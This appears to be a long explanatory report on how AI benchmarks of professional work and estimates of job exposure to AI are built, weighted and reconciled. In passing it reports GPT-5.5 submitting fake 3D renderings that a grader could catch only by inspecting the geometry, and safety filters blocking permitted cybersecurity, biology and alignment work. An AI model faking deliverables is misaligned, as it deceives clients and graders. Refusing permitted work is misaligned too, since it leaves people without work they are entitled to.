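Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They score each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs. A task with a 60% success rate scores 0.04, and a task at 0% or 100% scores 1. Because a model that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, the measure is useful only alongside a pass rate. The researchers found that reliability, a broader score that includes consistency, had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models.

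### How weights change the total

An overall score also depends on how much each task counts. Weighting tasks equally suits a claim about how many kinds of task a model can do, weighting them by time suits a claim about hours of work, and weighting them by wages suits a claim about the pay for those hours.

| Task | Pass rate | Hours a week | Hourly pay | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare routine court forms | 95% | 20 | $25 | $500 |
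| Search public records | 80% | 10 | $30 | $300 |
| Draft contracts | 50% | 10 | $80 | $800 |

The same results give three different totals.

| Weights | Mean pass rate | Share passed at an 80% bar |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 67% |
| Time | 80% | 75% |
| Wages | 70% | 50% |

Weighting tasks by time raises this model's score because it does well on the forms that fill half the week, while weighting by wages lowers it because lawyers' time is expensive. Within a single occupation, the two methods give the same result if everyone earns the same hourly rate. O\*NET's task ratings cannot replace either set of weights because they do not measure hours.

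Weighting makes a smaller difference in the MIT survey. The average pass rate is 60.0% if each rating counts equally, 62.2% if each of the 22 job families counts equally, and about 57.6% if families are weighted by the hours their rated tasks would take a person. The last figure is lower because computing, management and engineering have long tasks and below-average pass rates. Weighting individual tasks by length would probably lower it further, since longer tasks also tend to have lower pass rates within many families.

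Unequal weights also make a total less precise, because a few heavy items can dominate it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the value of each GDPval item by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. The average is $391, but the most valuable item is worth $32,029. With value weights, that one item would make up about 6% of the total for all 1,320. A rough formula for the loss of precision is

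effective number of items = n ÷ (1 + (standard deviation of the weights ÷ their mean)²)

For GDPval's dollar values, this gives 1,320 ÷ (1 + 3.31²), or about 110 items.

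## What current suites report and why their figures differ

The best published scores on professional work range from 12% on GDPx to more than 70% on GDPval. The suites test different work, define success differently and include different models, so most of that gap is weak evidence of how good AI is.

| Suite | Date of result | Scope | Criterion | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | September 2025 | 44 mostly digital occupations | An expert prefers the output to a professional's, or calls a tie | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 (later models exceed 70%) |
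| JobBench | May 2026 | Harder half of a set from 35 occupations | Weighted share of rubrics met in full | 45.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Remote Labor Index | November 2026 | 240 freelance projects in 23 categories | A reasonable client would accept the work | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 2026 | Public items from 55 subdomains | Full marks on the item | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 |
| GDPx | 2 November 2026 | 11 high-value domains | Overall score on hard tasks for agents | 12% |

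Several of these figures are already out of date. Li and colleagues reported GDPval scores above 70% in May 2026, which leaves the benchmark little room to separate the strongest models. GDPval's public leaderboard gives two figures for each model, one with ties and one without. Epoch AI charts the figure without ties by default, so two websites can show different numbers for the same model.

The results for JobBench and Agents' Last Exam predate Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place on GDPx by 26 November, so the best score is probably now above 12%.

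### The rise on the Remote Labor Index

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a client would accept. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, scores had reached 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, more than 16 times the top score 13 months earlier, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

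Some of the rise came from a more favorable test setup. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the mid-2026 results, describes a loop in which a second agent inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project because its tokens cost more, compared with $50 for the other models. US export controls also interrupted Fable 5's run after 218 of the 240 projects. 新智元 gives its score as 16.1%, which matches 35 successes in 218 projects, while 15.8% matches 38 in 240. Even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22 projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the other two.

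The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human graders with AI judges. The judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its human-graded score and Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times its human-graded score. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

### MIT's results by job family

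*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* covers many more kinds of work than any suite in the table above. The July 2026 version contains 60,845 ratings of model outputs on 6,648 tasks. The survey includes 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and only one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, is also in the table.

The pass rates below are the shares of outputs that workers considered usable without edits, averaged across all models. A negative slope means success falls as tasks get longer, and an asterisk marks a slope statistically different from zero.

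| Job family | Ratings | Pass rate | Average hours for a person | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 5.1 | 0.06 |
| Construction and extraction | 665 | 68.4% | 12.1 | −0.04 |
| Healthcare support | 1,060 | 68.0% | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 175 | 68.0% | 4.5 | 0.21 |
| Production | 1,425 | 67.9% | 3.3 | −0.03 |
| Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 355 | 66.8% | 6.6 | 0.07 |
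| Transportation and material moving | 1,110 | 66.0% | 1.4 | −0.10 |
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | 2.9 | −0.39* |
| Protective service | 925 | 64.9% | 5.8 | −0.15 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | 3.8 | −0.06 |
| Food preparation and serving | 1,275 | 64.8% | 2.4 | −0.01 |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14* |
| Sales | 2,965 | 62.6% | 4.8 | −0.18* |
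| Community and social service | 2,015 | 61.5% | 11.2 | −0.24* |
| Education and library | 6,050 | 61.0% | 7.5 | −0.15* |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 3,955 | 57.4% | 14.1 | −0.18* |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28* |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% | 13.7 | −0.18* |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29* |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% | 21.3 | −0.34* |
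| Life, physical and social science | 3,750 | 54.8% | 16.3 | −0.24* |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 | 0.07 |

Models did worst in office professions with long tasks and best on the written parts of hands-on jobs. Task length cannot fully explain the difference, since construction tasks average 12 hours and have one of the highest pass rates.

Legal work's last place is uncertain because its 600 ratings cover 120 test items, and the same worker rated all five outputs for an item. The margin of error on 49.8% is about four percentage points if those five ratings are independent and nine if they always agree. The 19-point gap between legal and repair work is too large to be chance, but the five-point gap between legal work and the sciences could be.

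### Task length and the logistic model

To measure how success depends on length, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* uses a logistic model. The model works with the odds of success, which are p ÷ (1 − p) for a success rate p. A rate of 60% means odds of 1.5. The natural logarithm of the odds then falls in a straight line as tasks get longer:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(T)

T is the time a person would need, and the slope β is the change in the log-odds for each tenfold increase in T. With T in minutes, the survey's estimates across all models are α = 1.02 and β = −0.27.

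In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found a much steeper decline. Kwa and colleagues tested models on research and software tasks that take people from a few seconds to several hours, and their data give a slope of −1.08. The table compares the two slopes. For a fair comparison, both curves start from the MIT figure for a 2.5-hour task.

| Time for a person | Success with MIT's slope | Success with METR's slope |
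|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 73% | 93% |
| 15 minutes | 67% | 82% |
| 2.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 25 hours | 54% | 34% |
| 250 hours | 47% | 15% |

The two slopes imply different kinds of disruption. If METR's steeper slope applies to most work, models will go from usually failing to usually succeeding on tasks of a given length within a short time, a pattern the MIT researchers call "crashing waves". If the slope is flat, models will improve gradually on short and long tasks together, like a rising tide, and workers will get more warning.

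### The rise between 2024 and 2025

For frontier models, the MIT researchers added each model's release date to the equation:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.411 × (years since January 2023)

The odds of success grow by a factor of about 1.5 each year, which raises the success rate on 1.5-hour tasks from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across the range of task lengths, success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. The same equation gives about 81% for a frontier model released in December 2026, but that is a projection from older models.

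"Frontier" is used broadly here. The early 2024 group consists of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen2-72B, and the late 2025 group includes smaller models such as GPT-5-mini. The trend therefore describes good models from each period, and the best ones may have done better.

According to the fitted equations in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by similar margins, eight points on 15-minute tasks and nine points on 25-hour tasks. Larger models led smaller ones by nine points on the short tasks but only six on the long ones.

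The survey also reports that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This sounds much faster than a rise of ten points a year, but both figures describe the same progress:

doubling time = log₁₀(2) × |β| ÷ yearly gain in log-odds = 0.301 × 0.308 ÷ 0.411 ≈ 0.23 years

When success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a small improvement in success greatly increases the task length a model can handle at a given success rate. With METR's slope of −1.08 and the same yearly gain in success, the doubling time would be 9.5 months. Doubling times from suites with different slopes are therefore not comparable, and the MIT researchers prefer to track success rates.

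### Why MIT and METR disagree about long tasks

METR's data include very short tasks, such as writing a single programming command, on which models almost never fail. These tasks could make the curve look steeper. But when the MIT researchers removed the shortest ones, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99, which closes about a ninth of the gap.

The MIT researchers also fitted a curve to each model separately, and even the steeper ones were much flatter than METR's. The steepest slope for any job family was −0.39. Pooling models therefore does not fully explain the difference, although it can flatten a curve. If one model starts failing at ten minutes and another at ten hours, their average declines gently even though each model's own curve is steep.

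#### Errors in reported duration

Workers in the MIT survey estimated how long each task would take, and errors in those estimates weaken the measured link between task length and success. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* tests this effect with a simulation that starts from METR's slope and adds random error to the survey's durations. The slope flattens to −0.27 only when the median error is 5.5-fold, which would make half of all two-hour tasks appear to take less than 22 minutes or more than 11 hours. The researchers consider errors that large implausible.

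The simulation probably sets the bar too high. It treats the workers' estimates as the true durations and adds error to them, although those estimates already contain whatever mistakes the workers made. The standard correction starts from the spread of the reported durations:

observed slope ≈ true slope × (1 − variance of the errors ÷ variance of the reported durations)

with both variances on the log₁₀ scale. The middle 80% of reported durations run from half an hour to 25 hours, which implies a variance of about 0.44. On that basis, a median error of about 2.4-fold would be enough to turn −1.08 into −0.27.

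People could easily be wrong by that much about a scenario they have just read, but the middle 80% of tasks would then really take between about one and seven hours, a narrow range for work across the whole economy. Smaller errors would still matter, since a median error of 1.5-fold would imply a true slope of about −0.32, and a twofold error about −0.49.

#### Errors in the ratings

Rating errors also flatten the curve, since they shrink the gap between high and low pass rates. The misclassification formula for pass rates gives a simple rule near the middle of the curve, if both kinds of error are equally common:

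observed slope ≈ true slope × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rating errors could account for the whole gap only if sensitivity plus specificity minus one were 0.27 ÷ 1.08 = 0.25. Workers would then judge only 62.5% of outputs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

If the error rates are the same throughout, the survey's results rule out a value of 0.25, because observed pass rates could then differ by at most 25 percentage points. The fitted rates for frontier models range from 44% on the longest tasks in early 2024 to about 77% on six-minute tasks in late 2025, a difference of 33 points.

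More ordinary mistakes could still explain a good part of the gap when they act together. Suppose workers judge 85% of outputs correctly and their duration estimates have a median error of twofold. Starting from METR's slope without the shortest tasks, the survey would show

−0.99 × 0.70 × 0.55 ≈ −0.38

which is much closer to −0.27 than to −1.08. Both error rates are assumptions, since only one worker rated each item.

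#### The kind of task

The MIT researchers think the figures differ mainly because the two studies probably tested different work. Many of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have one correct result, and a single mistake can ruin the attempt. A staff schedule or training plan can have a weak section and still be usable.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* puts this idea into a simple model. A task contains critical steps, and an AI model fails if it makes a fatal mistake before the last one. The slope is steep when longer tasks contain many more critical steps, and flat when the extra time goes into work where mistakes matter less.

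Subject matter alone cannot explain the difference, though, because the slope is only −0.29 even for the survey's computing and mathematics tasks, which are the closest to METR's. The form of the test may matter more. A survey item supplies all the facts in a short text and requires an answer of at most 700 words, even if the job would take a person 20 hours. The model skips the searching, testing and correcting that would fill most of those hours, and where an agent can go wrong.

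On the Remote Labor Index, where agents have to produce complete deliverables, longer projects were not consistently harder, according to 新智元. This fits the view that METR's pattern is specific to certain kinds of work, but the support is weak because the three models behind the finding succeeded on only about 15, 20 and 38 projects.

### Different results within one domain

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) shows how much success rates can vary within a single company. Staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

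Task length could hardly produce a difference that large. With MIT's slope, success would fall from 79% to 25% only if the coding tasks took about a billion times as long. Even with METR's slope, they would have to take about 175 times as long.

The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret, because researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. If they learned over the summer which tasks agents do well and assigned more of them, the success rate would have risen even with the same agents. If they assigned harder tasks instead, the figures understate how much the agents improved. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every few months would separate changes in the agents from changes in the choice of tasks.

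### How 12% and 60% can both be right

The same model can score very differently on different suites. GPT-5.5 scored 42.7% on JobBench, 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The ranking of models also changes. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, but Fable 5 completed more than twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index.

On GDPx's legal and finance tasks, Kan and colleagues found that "basically every model scores exactly 0". In the MIT survey, models at least a year older passed 49.8% of legal items and 55.6% of business and finance items. Models have not become worse at law, so the difference must come from the tests, which select tasks differently. Kan and colleagues look for tasks that the best models fail, and they stress how much expertise it takes to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that those models solve less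 than 20% of the time. The MIT researchers kept only scenarios that GPT-5 rated as possible for a language model.

A score of zero is also based on few tasks. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains, or about 19 per domain if they are evenly spread. A model that could solve 15% of such legal tasks would still have a 5% chance of failing all 19.

A suite's figures depend on whether it gives credit for partly correct work. Agents' Last Exam reports both an average score, which includes that credit, and the share of items with full marks. On the easiest of its three tiers, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex agent averaged 64.7% but got full marks on only 38.1% of items. On the hardest tier, it averaged 11.2% and got full marks on none. JobBench falls between these approaches. Li and colleagues group its criteria into chains and give credit for a chain only if the agent meets every criterion in it. An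 agent that fails one chain can still earn points for the others.

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work show an even larger effect. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% on the scoring rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of those newer models, nor any of the four others tested in November, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. AI could therefore be reported as doing 65% of the work or none of the jobs, depending on whether the report uses the average rubric score or the employee standard.

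The MIT survey gives the model every fact it needs, while the agent suites make it open files, use software and decide what matters. In these suites, the software around the model also affects the result. On Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of items in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another coding agent. They attributed about three-quarters of its failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach, and most of the rest to poor execution.

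Safety filters can also lower scores. Kan and colleagues report that filters against dangerous requests sometimes blocked work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which reduced the GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A refusal is as useless as a wrong answer to a customer who needs that work, but it does not show that the model lacks the skill.

A law firm's drafting requests can show how selection, criterion and context combine. Suppose two-thirds of the requests are routine and the rest are difficult, and a model produces usable drafts for 80% of the routine requests and 20% of the difficult ones.

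| Test | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, usable drafts | ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% | 60% |
| Difficult requests only | 20% | 20% |
| The draft must also meet every point of a strict rubric, as three-quarters of the usable ones do | 20% × ¾ | 15% |
| The model must also find the facts in the client's files, and does so four times out of five | 15% × ⅘ | 12% |

The model is the same in every row. If the firm's own staff collect the facts and give the model only routine requests, the 80% is the best guide to its results, and neither headline figure shows it.

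## How measured performance differs from estimated exposure

Evaluation suites test whether a model's work is acceptable, whereas exposure estimates concern how much time a worker could save with the model's help. For example, a model might draft a will that overlooks the spouse's claim to the estate. The draft would fail the test, but it may still halve the time a lawyer needs to write a good will. Exposure estimates can also cover the thousands of tasks that no suite has tested.

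### The exposure rubric

The best-known rubric comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Raters judge whether a language model would cut the time a worker of average skill needs for a task by at least half, at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
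| E0, no exposure | The model saves less than half the time or lowers the quality | Repairing faulty products found in an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | A chatbot alone saves at least half the time | Translating a text |
| E2, exposure with added software | A chatbot alone does not, but software built on it could | Negotiating purchases or contracts |

A fourth label, E3, marks tasks that need image capabilities, but Eloundou and colleagues merge it with E2 in their analysis. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

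They then add up the labels for each occupation in three ways:

α = share of tasks labelled E1

β = share labelled E1 + half the share labelled E2

ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

Suppose raters label three of a lawyer's 22 tasks E1, 12 E2 and seven E0. If the tasks count equally, α is 14%, β is 41% and ζ is 68%. Estimates for the whole US workforce also depend on the measure. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 3% of US workers had at least half their tasks exposed under α, about 19% under β and 49% under ζ. They use β by default, as do most later studies that borrow their ratings.

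### Who rated the tasks, and how far they agreed

Eloundou and colleagues labelled many tasks and activities themselves and hired annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. GPT-4 rated every task separately. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. They mostly rated detailed work activities without knowing which jobs these belonged to. One such activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails confirmations.

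| Total | Human and GPT-4 labels agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| α | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| β | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| ζ | 82.1% | 0.65 |

People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks for α, but they would have agreed on 75% by chance, because people labelled only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed and GPT-4 about 14%. Corrected for chance, their agreement is about 0.23 for α, compared with 0.64 for ζ. They therefore agreed fairly well on which tasks a model could speed up with the right software, but poorly on which tasks a chatbot could speed up alone.

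Labels from a model also depend on its prompt and settings. When Eloundou and colleagues reworded the rubric slightly, GPT-4's two sets of β labels agreed on 76% of tasks. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of newer models' labels. Fewer than 1.6% changed when the models also received news articles, research abstracts and facts about the workplace, though this stability doesn't show that the labels are correct.

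Felten, Raj and Seamans estimated exposure without scoring tasks. They linked AI's capabilities to the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation, such as written comprehension, and scored each occupation by the abilities it requires. Because this method scores lawyers as a whole and not individual tasks such as drafting a will, researchers can't compare its scores with pass rates on tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found that these scores had little relation to their own exposure scores once they controlled for other exposure measures.

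### How much added software should count

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi show in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) that the half weight β gives to tasks needing added software has a very large effect on how many workers count as exposed. They had seven open-weight models rerate the O\*NET tasks with a 2026 rubric, which assumes an agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs. They then counted the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 under different weights.

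| Weight on tasks that need added software or image capabilities | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Seven models' 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The same 2023 ratings can give a count of 5.5 million or 74.1 million exposed workers, depending on the weight. The weight also determines whether the newer ratings show more or less exposure than the old ones.

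Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the weight, because it depends on how much credit people want to give software that nobody has built. This is right for a forecast, but once the software exists, a suite's builders can run the model inside it and count how often the work passes.

### Exposure by simulation

For ECONEVALS, Wan and colleagues replaced the single label with a simulated interview, in which a labour economist questions a worker played by a language model. The estimate for each task takes six steps.

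1. The model invents a job title, an employer and a number of years' experience, and describes the task in more detail.
2. It divides the task into steps and estimates how many minutes each takes without AI.
3. It reads a prompt that a model wrote for the task, together with a chatbot's answer.
4. It goes back through the steps and estimates how many minutes a chatbot with the abilities shown in that answer would save on each.
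5. A language model removes any steps that really belong to the worker's other tasks.
6. The researchers divide the minutes saved by the original minutes. They run the whole process three times, take the median and sort it into one of four bands.

In the example of the computer programmer, the eight steps take 290 minutes and the chatbot saves 115 of them, or 40%. The simulated programmer expects to save 25 of the 45 minutes spent on the core algorithm, but only 10 of the 45 spent on reviewing existing code. (These totals still include some steps that the fifth stage removes.)

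#### The restaurant reservations example

One of a restaurant host's tasks is to receive and record reservations. Wan and colleagues first rated this task with Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's updated version of the rubric by Eloundou and colleagues, which gave an estimated time saving of 80–100%. The simulation gave a saving of 0–25%. The explanation generated for the simulated host was that a chatbot could do little for the waiting list unless somebody connected it to the restaurant's systems, and the sample answer did not demonstrate such a connection.

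Eloundou and colleagues labelled a very similar activity, scheduling dining reservations, as E2. They noted that booking services such as Resy already do this, and that someone could build a way for a language model to use them. The same work therefore counts as almost fully, half or barely exposed.

These ratings differ mainly in the software they assume. None of them measures how often a model would book the right table. To measure that, a builder could connect an agent to a booking system, give it 100 calls from customers and count the correct reservations.

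#### The totals

The simulation also gives lower results than the rubric overall. Of the 857 occupations Wan and colleagues examined, 46.6% had an estimated time saving of 25% or more on at least half their tasks under the simulation, compared with 68.7% under the rubric. Neither figure is comparable with the 19% from Eloundou and colleagues, who counted workers instead of occupations and required a saving of 50%.

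### What supports the simulated estimates

Wan and colleagues consider the simulation more realistic because the simulated worker sees what a chatbot produced. This is an advantage over a bare list of capabilities. However, no person scores the chatbot's answer. Language models write the prompt, answer it and rate how useful the answer is, so a mistaken idea of the job can pass through every stage. Wan and colleagues report no comparison with the time real workers take.

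The best evidence for the simulation comes from usage. The simulation estimates a saving of at least a quarter for 73.3% of the 2,017 tasks with some recorded Claude use, and for roughly a third of the remaining tasks. The estimates therefore contain information about where people find a chatbot useful. Part of the match could simply be because the model was trained on a lot of text about AI at work, including which tasks people use it for.

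The highest estimates deserve more caution. Wan and colleagues tested how well the importance of basic skills, such as writing and mathematics, predicts an occupation's exposure. When they counted tasks with savings of at least 25%, these skills explained about 72% of the variation in the simulation's estimates and 74% in the rubric's. When they counted only tasks with savings of at least 50%, the shares fell to 8.5% for the simulation and 53% for the rubric. They conclude that highly exposed tasks are spread across many kinds of occupation, but the simulation's highest ratings may instead be largely noise.

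A lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate. To check the simulation directly, researchers could ask a few hundred workers to divide their own tasks into steps and time themselves with and without a chatbot.

The simulation is useful even without this check because it records why savings are small. Physical work is the most common obstacle. Privacy rules and proprietary systems are the main obstacles that do not come from the limits of chatbots, and a company can do something about both.

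### Observed usage

Usage records show what people have already tried. Of the tasks on which Wan and colleagues expected savings of at least a quarter, 79.4% had little or no Claude use. These include calculating an online merchant's revenue and expenses and administering an architect's construction contracts.

The cutoff probably inflates this share. To count as used, a task must make up at least 0.0025% of Claude's work-related traffic. If people spread their requests evenly across all 18,796 tasks, each would receive about 0.0053%, only around twice the cutoff. A task in a small occupation can therefore miss the cutoff even if people in that occupation use Claude as much as anyone else.

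#### Anthropic's observed exposure

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic combines its usage records with the β ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores above zero only if its β rating is 0.5 or 1 and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Fully automated use counts in full, and use that assists a person counts as half. Anthropic then averages the task scores for each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

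Language models could help with 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematics, according to the β ratings, but observed exposure for the same group was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of all workers were in occupations with an observed exposure of zero.

The task of authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies has the highest β exposure rating, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Anthropic thinks the rating is right and suggests that legal limits, software requirements and human checks can hold back such uses. Neither the rating nor the lack of observed use measures whether a model would authorize the right refills.

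Anthropic also reports that 97% of Claude use falls on tasks with a β rating of 0.5 or 1. About 55% of all tasks have such a rating, so this is good evidence for the rubric's broad division. But observed exposure is not an independent check on the rubric because, as Mouchel and colleagues point out, a task labelled E0 scores zero no matter how often people use Claude for it.

#### Weak agreement within office work

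Mouchel and colleagues then looked only at tasks that the 2023 ratings class as exposed. When one task with Claude use and one without are picked at random, β ranks the used task higher about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The 2026 ratings rank the used task higher 64% to 67% of the time.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) presents an index of how far AI could learn tasks through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Across occupations, the index has a correlation of 0.91–0.92 with the exposure measure β. The correlation falls to 0.38–0.43 when both measures exclude tasks that the rating models consider physically infeasible.

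The two indices measure different things, so they should not match perfectly, but most of their agreement seems to come from both giving manual work low scores. Exposure estimates separate office work from manual work well, but they are much less reliable at ranking tasks within office work, which most evaluation suites test.

#### Microsoft's applicability score

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, add a rough measure of success. At Microsoft, they matched 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024 to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities. Each activity that reached 0.05% of use adds to an occupation's score:

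contribution = completion rate × scope share × weight of the activity in the occupation

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which, according to a language model, Copilot finished what the user wanted. The scope share is the share in which Copilot showed it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. If the completion rate is 80%, the scope share is 50%, and the activity makes up 10% of the occupation, the activity adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04 to the occupation's score. The researchers calculate one score for what users wanted to do and another for what Copilot did, then average them.

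The completion rate is a poor substitute for a pass rate. Across activities, it correlates with users' thumbs-up ratings at more than 0.75, but users cannot always tell whether an answer is right. In a separate check on other conversations, the classifier agreed with people at a kappa of 0.29 in one comparison and 0.12 in another, while people agreed with each other at only 0.25.

Microsoft's scores have an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 with the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Compared with Microsoft's scores, the earlier ratings seem too low for proofreaders and software developers. The scores rose during the nine months, mainly because users as a group tried a wider range of activities, while completion improved only a little. Tomlinson and colleagues think the wider range probably came from changes in who was using Copilot, because individual users narrowed their range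 of tasks over the same period.

Measures of this kind can disagree sharply about the same occupation. Legal support workers, most of whom are paralegals, score 0.06 on Microsoft's measure, the same as helpers in the construction trades. Mouchel and colleagues give paralegals 0.86 in the version of their index fitted to Claude use. The scales differ, but paralegals are near the bottom of one ranking and near the top of the other. A likely reason is that few paralegals put confidential files into a free consumer chatbot in 2024, even though a model that could read those files might have saved them a lot of time. Only a test on paralegals' work would show how well models do it.

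### High and low exposure, high and low performance

Exposure and measured performance can combine in four ways. Few published pass rates describe a single O\*NET task, so the table pairs each task with the closest available evidence.

| Exposure | Performance | Task | Evidence on exposure | Evidence on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Fixing errors in existing software | Eloundou and colleagues list editing code under direct exposure | The best published score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% at the time of OpenAI's 2026 audit |
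| High | Low | Preparing tax work for clients | Human raters gave tax preparers a ζ of 100% | The best model passed 10.8% of attempts on Surge AI's tax benchmark |
| Low | High | Writing a repair plan | Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks for motorcycle mechanics | Workers accepted 69.0% of outputs for repair occupations in the MIT survey |
| Low | Low | Representing a client in court | Anthropic describes it as beyond AI's reach | None of the suites tests it, and a text model cannot appear in court |

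The tax figures are consistent because a task can have high exposure and a low pass rate, as long as a competent person corrects the output. Surge AI marks an attempt as failed if it misses more than 5% of the criteria, but an accountant who spots a missing deadline might still finish the job in half the time.

The repair figures are consistent for a different reason. A model may write good repair plans, but a mechanic who spends 5% of the day on paperwork can save at most that much time by using it. The 69.0% is also an average across a job family, so it does not show how well models write any particular kind of plan.

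Low performance in court is assumed rather than measured, although the assumption is safe for text models. Benchmark builders seldom test tasks with low estimated exposure, so a low exposure rating is often used in place of a measured result.

### Why the ratings can be too high or too low

Some gaps between exposure and performance come from errors in the ratings. Raters usually work from a list of what AI can do, and the list may be too optimistic. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's rubric includes "Data analysis", "Business analytics" and "Idea generation", but Wan and colleagues think current models have probably not fully mastered these skills. A rater who assumes that models can do data analysis will rate most of an analyst's job as exposed, even if models often choose the wrong method for a company's messy records.

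In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, seven models gave tasks an average score of 0.47 when they relied on what they already knew. The average fell to 0.31 when they also received news, research and workplace facts and had to identify the step that takes most of the time. The added material did not clearly improve the models' ranking of tasks, which matched Claude use at least as well without it.

In their earlier paper, Mouchel and colleagues defended evidence-based ratings partly because human and model judges preferred them in over 72% of disagreements. In their later paper, they no longer treat such judgements as evidence, because they had not chosen the tasks at random.

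Capability lists also become outdated, which can make exposure estimates too low. The 2023 rubric describes a model that can take in 2,000 words and knows nothing from the past year unless the user supplies it. The image tool it describes cannot handle video or read exact measurements. Current agents can work through long files, search the web and operate software. In 2026, researchers were still using the 2023 scores to study employment.

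Updating the ratings raises some occupations' scores and lowers others. In the version that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude use, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Court reporters had scored 0.96 on the 2023 ratings but scored only 0.21 on the new ones, and general pediatricians dropped to 0.05, about a tenth of their earlier score. The new raters gave lower scores to work done in person or in real time. Court reporters' jobs did not change that much in three years, so their drop shows how much a score depends on the rubric and the raters.

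The 50% threshold can also hide good performance. If a model perfectly completes the 40% of a task that involves writing, and nobody can build software to help with the rest, the task is still rated E0.

### How an exposure filter changes a suite's results

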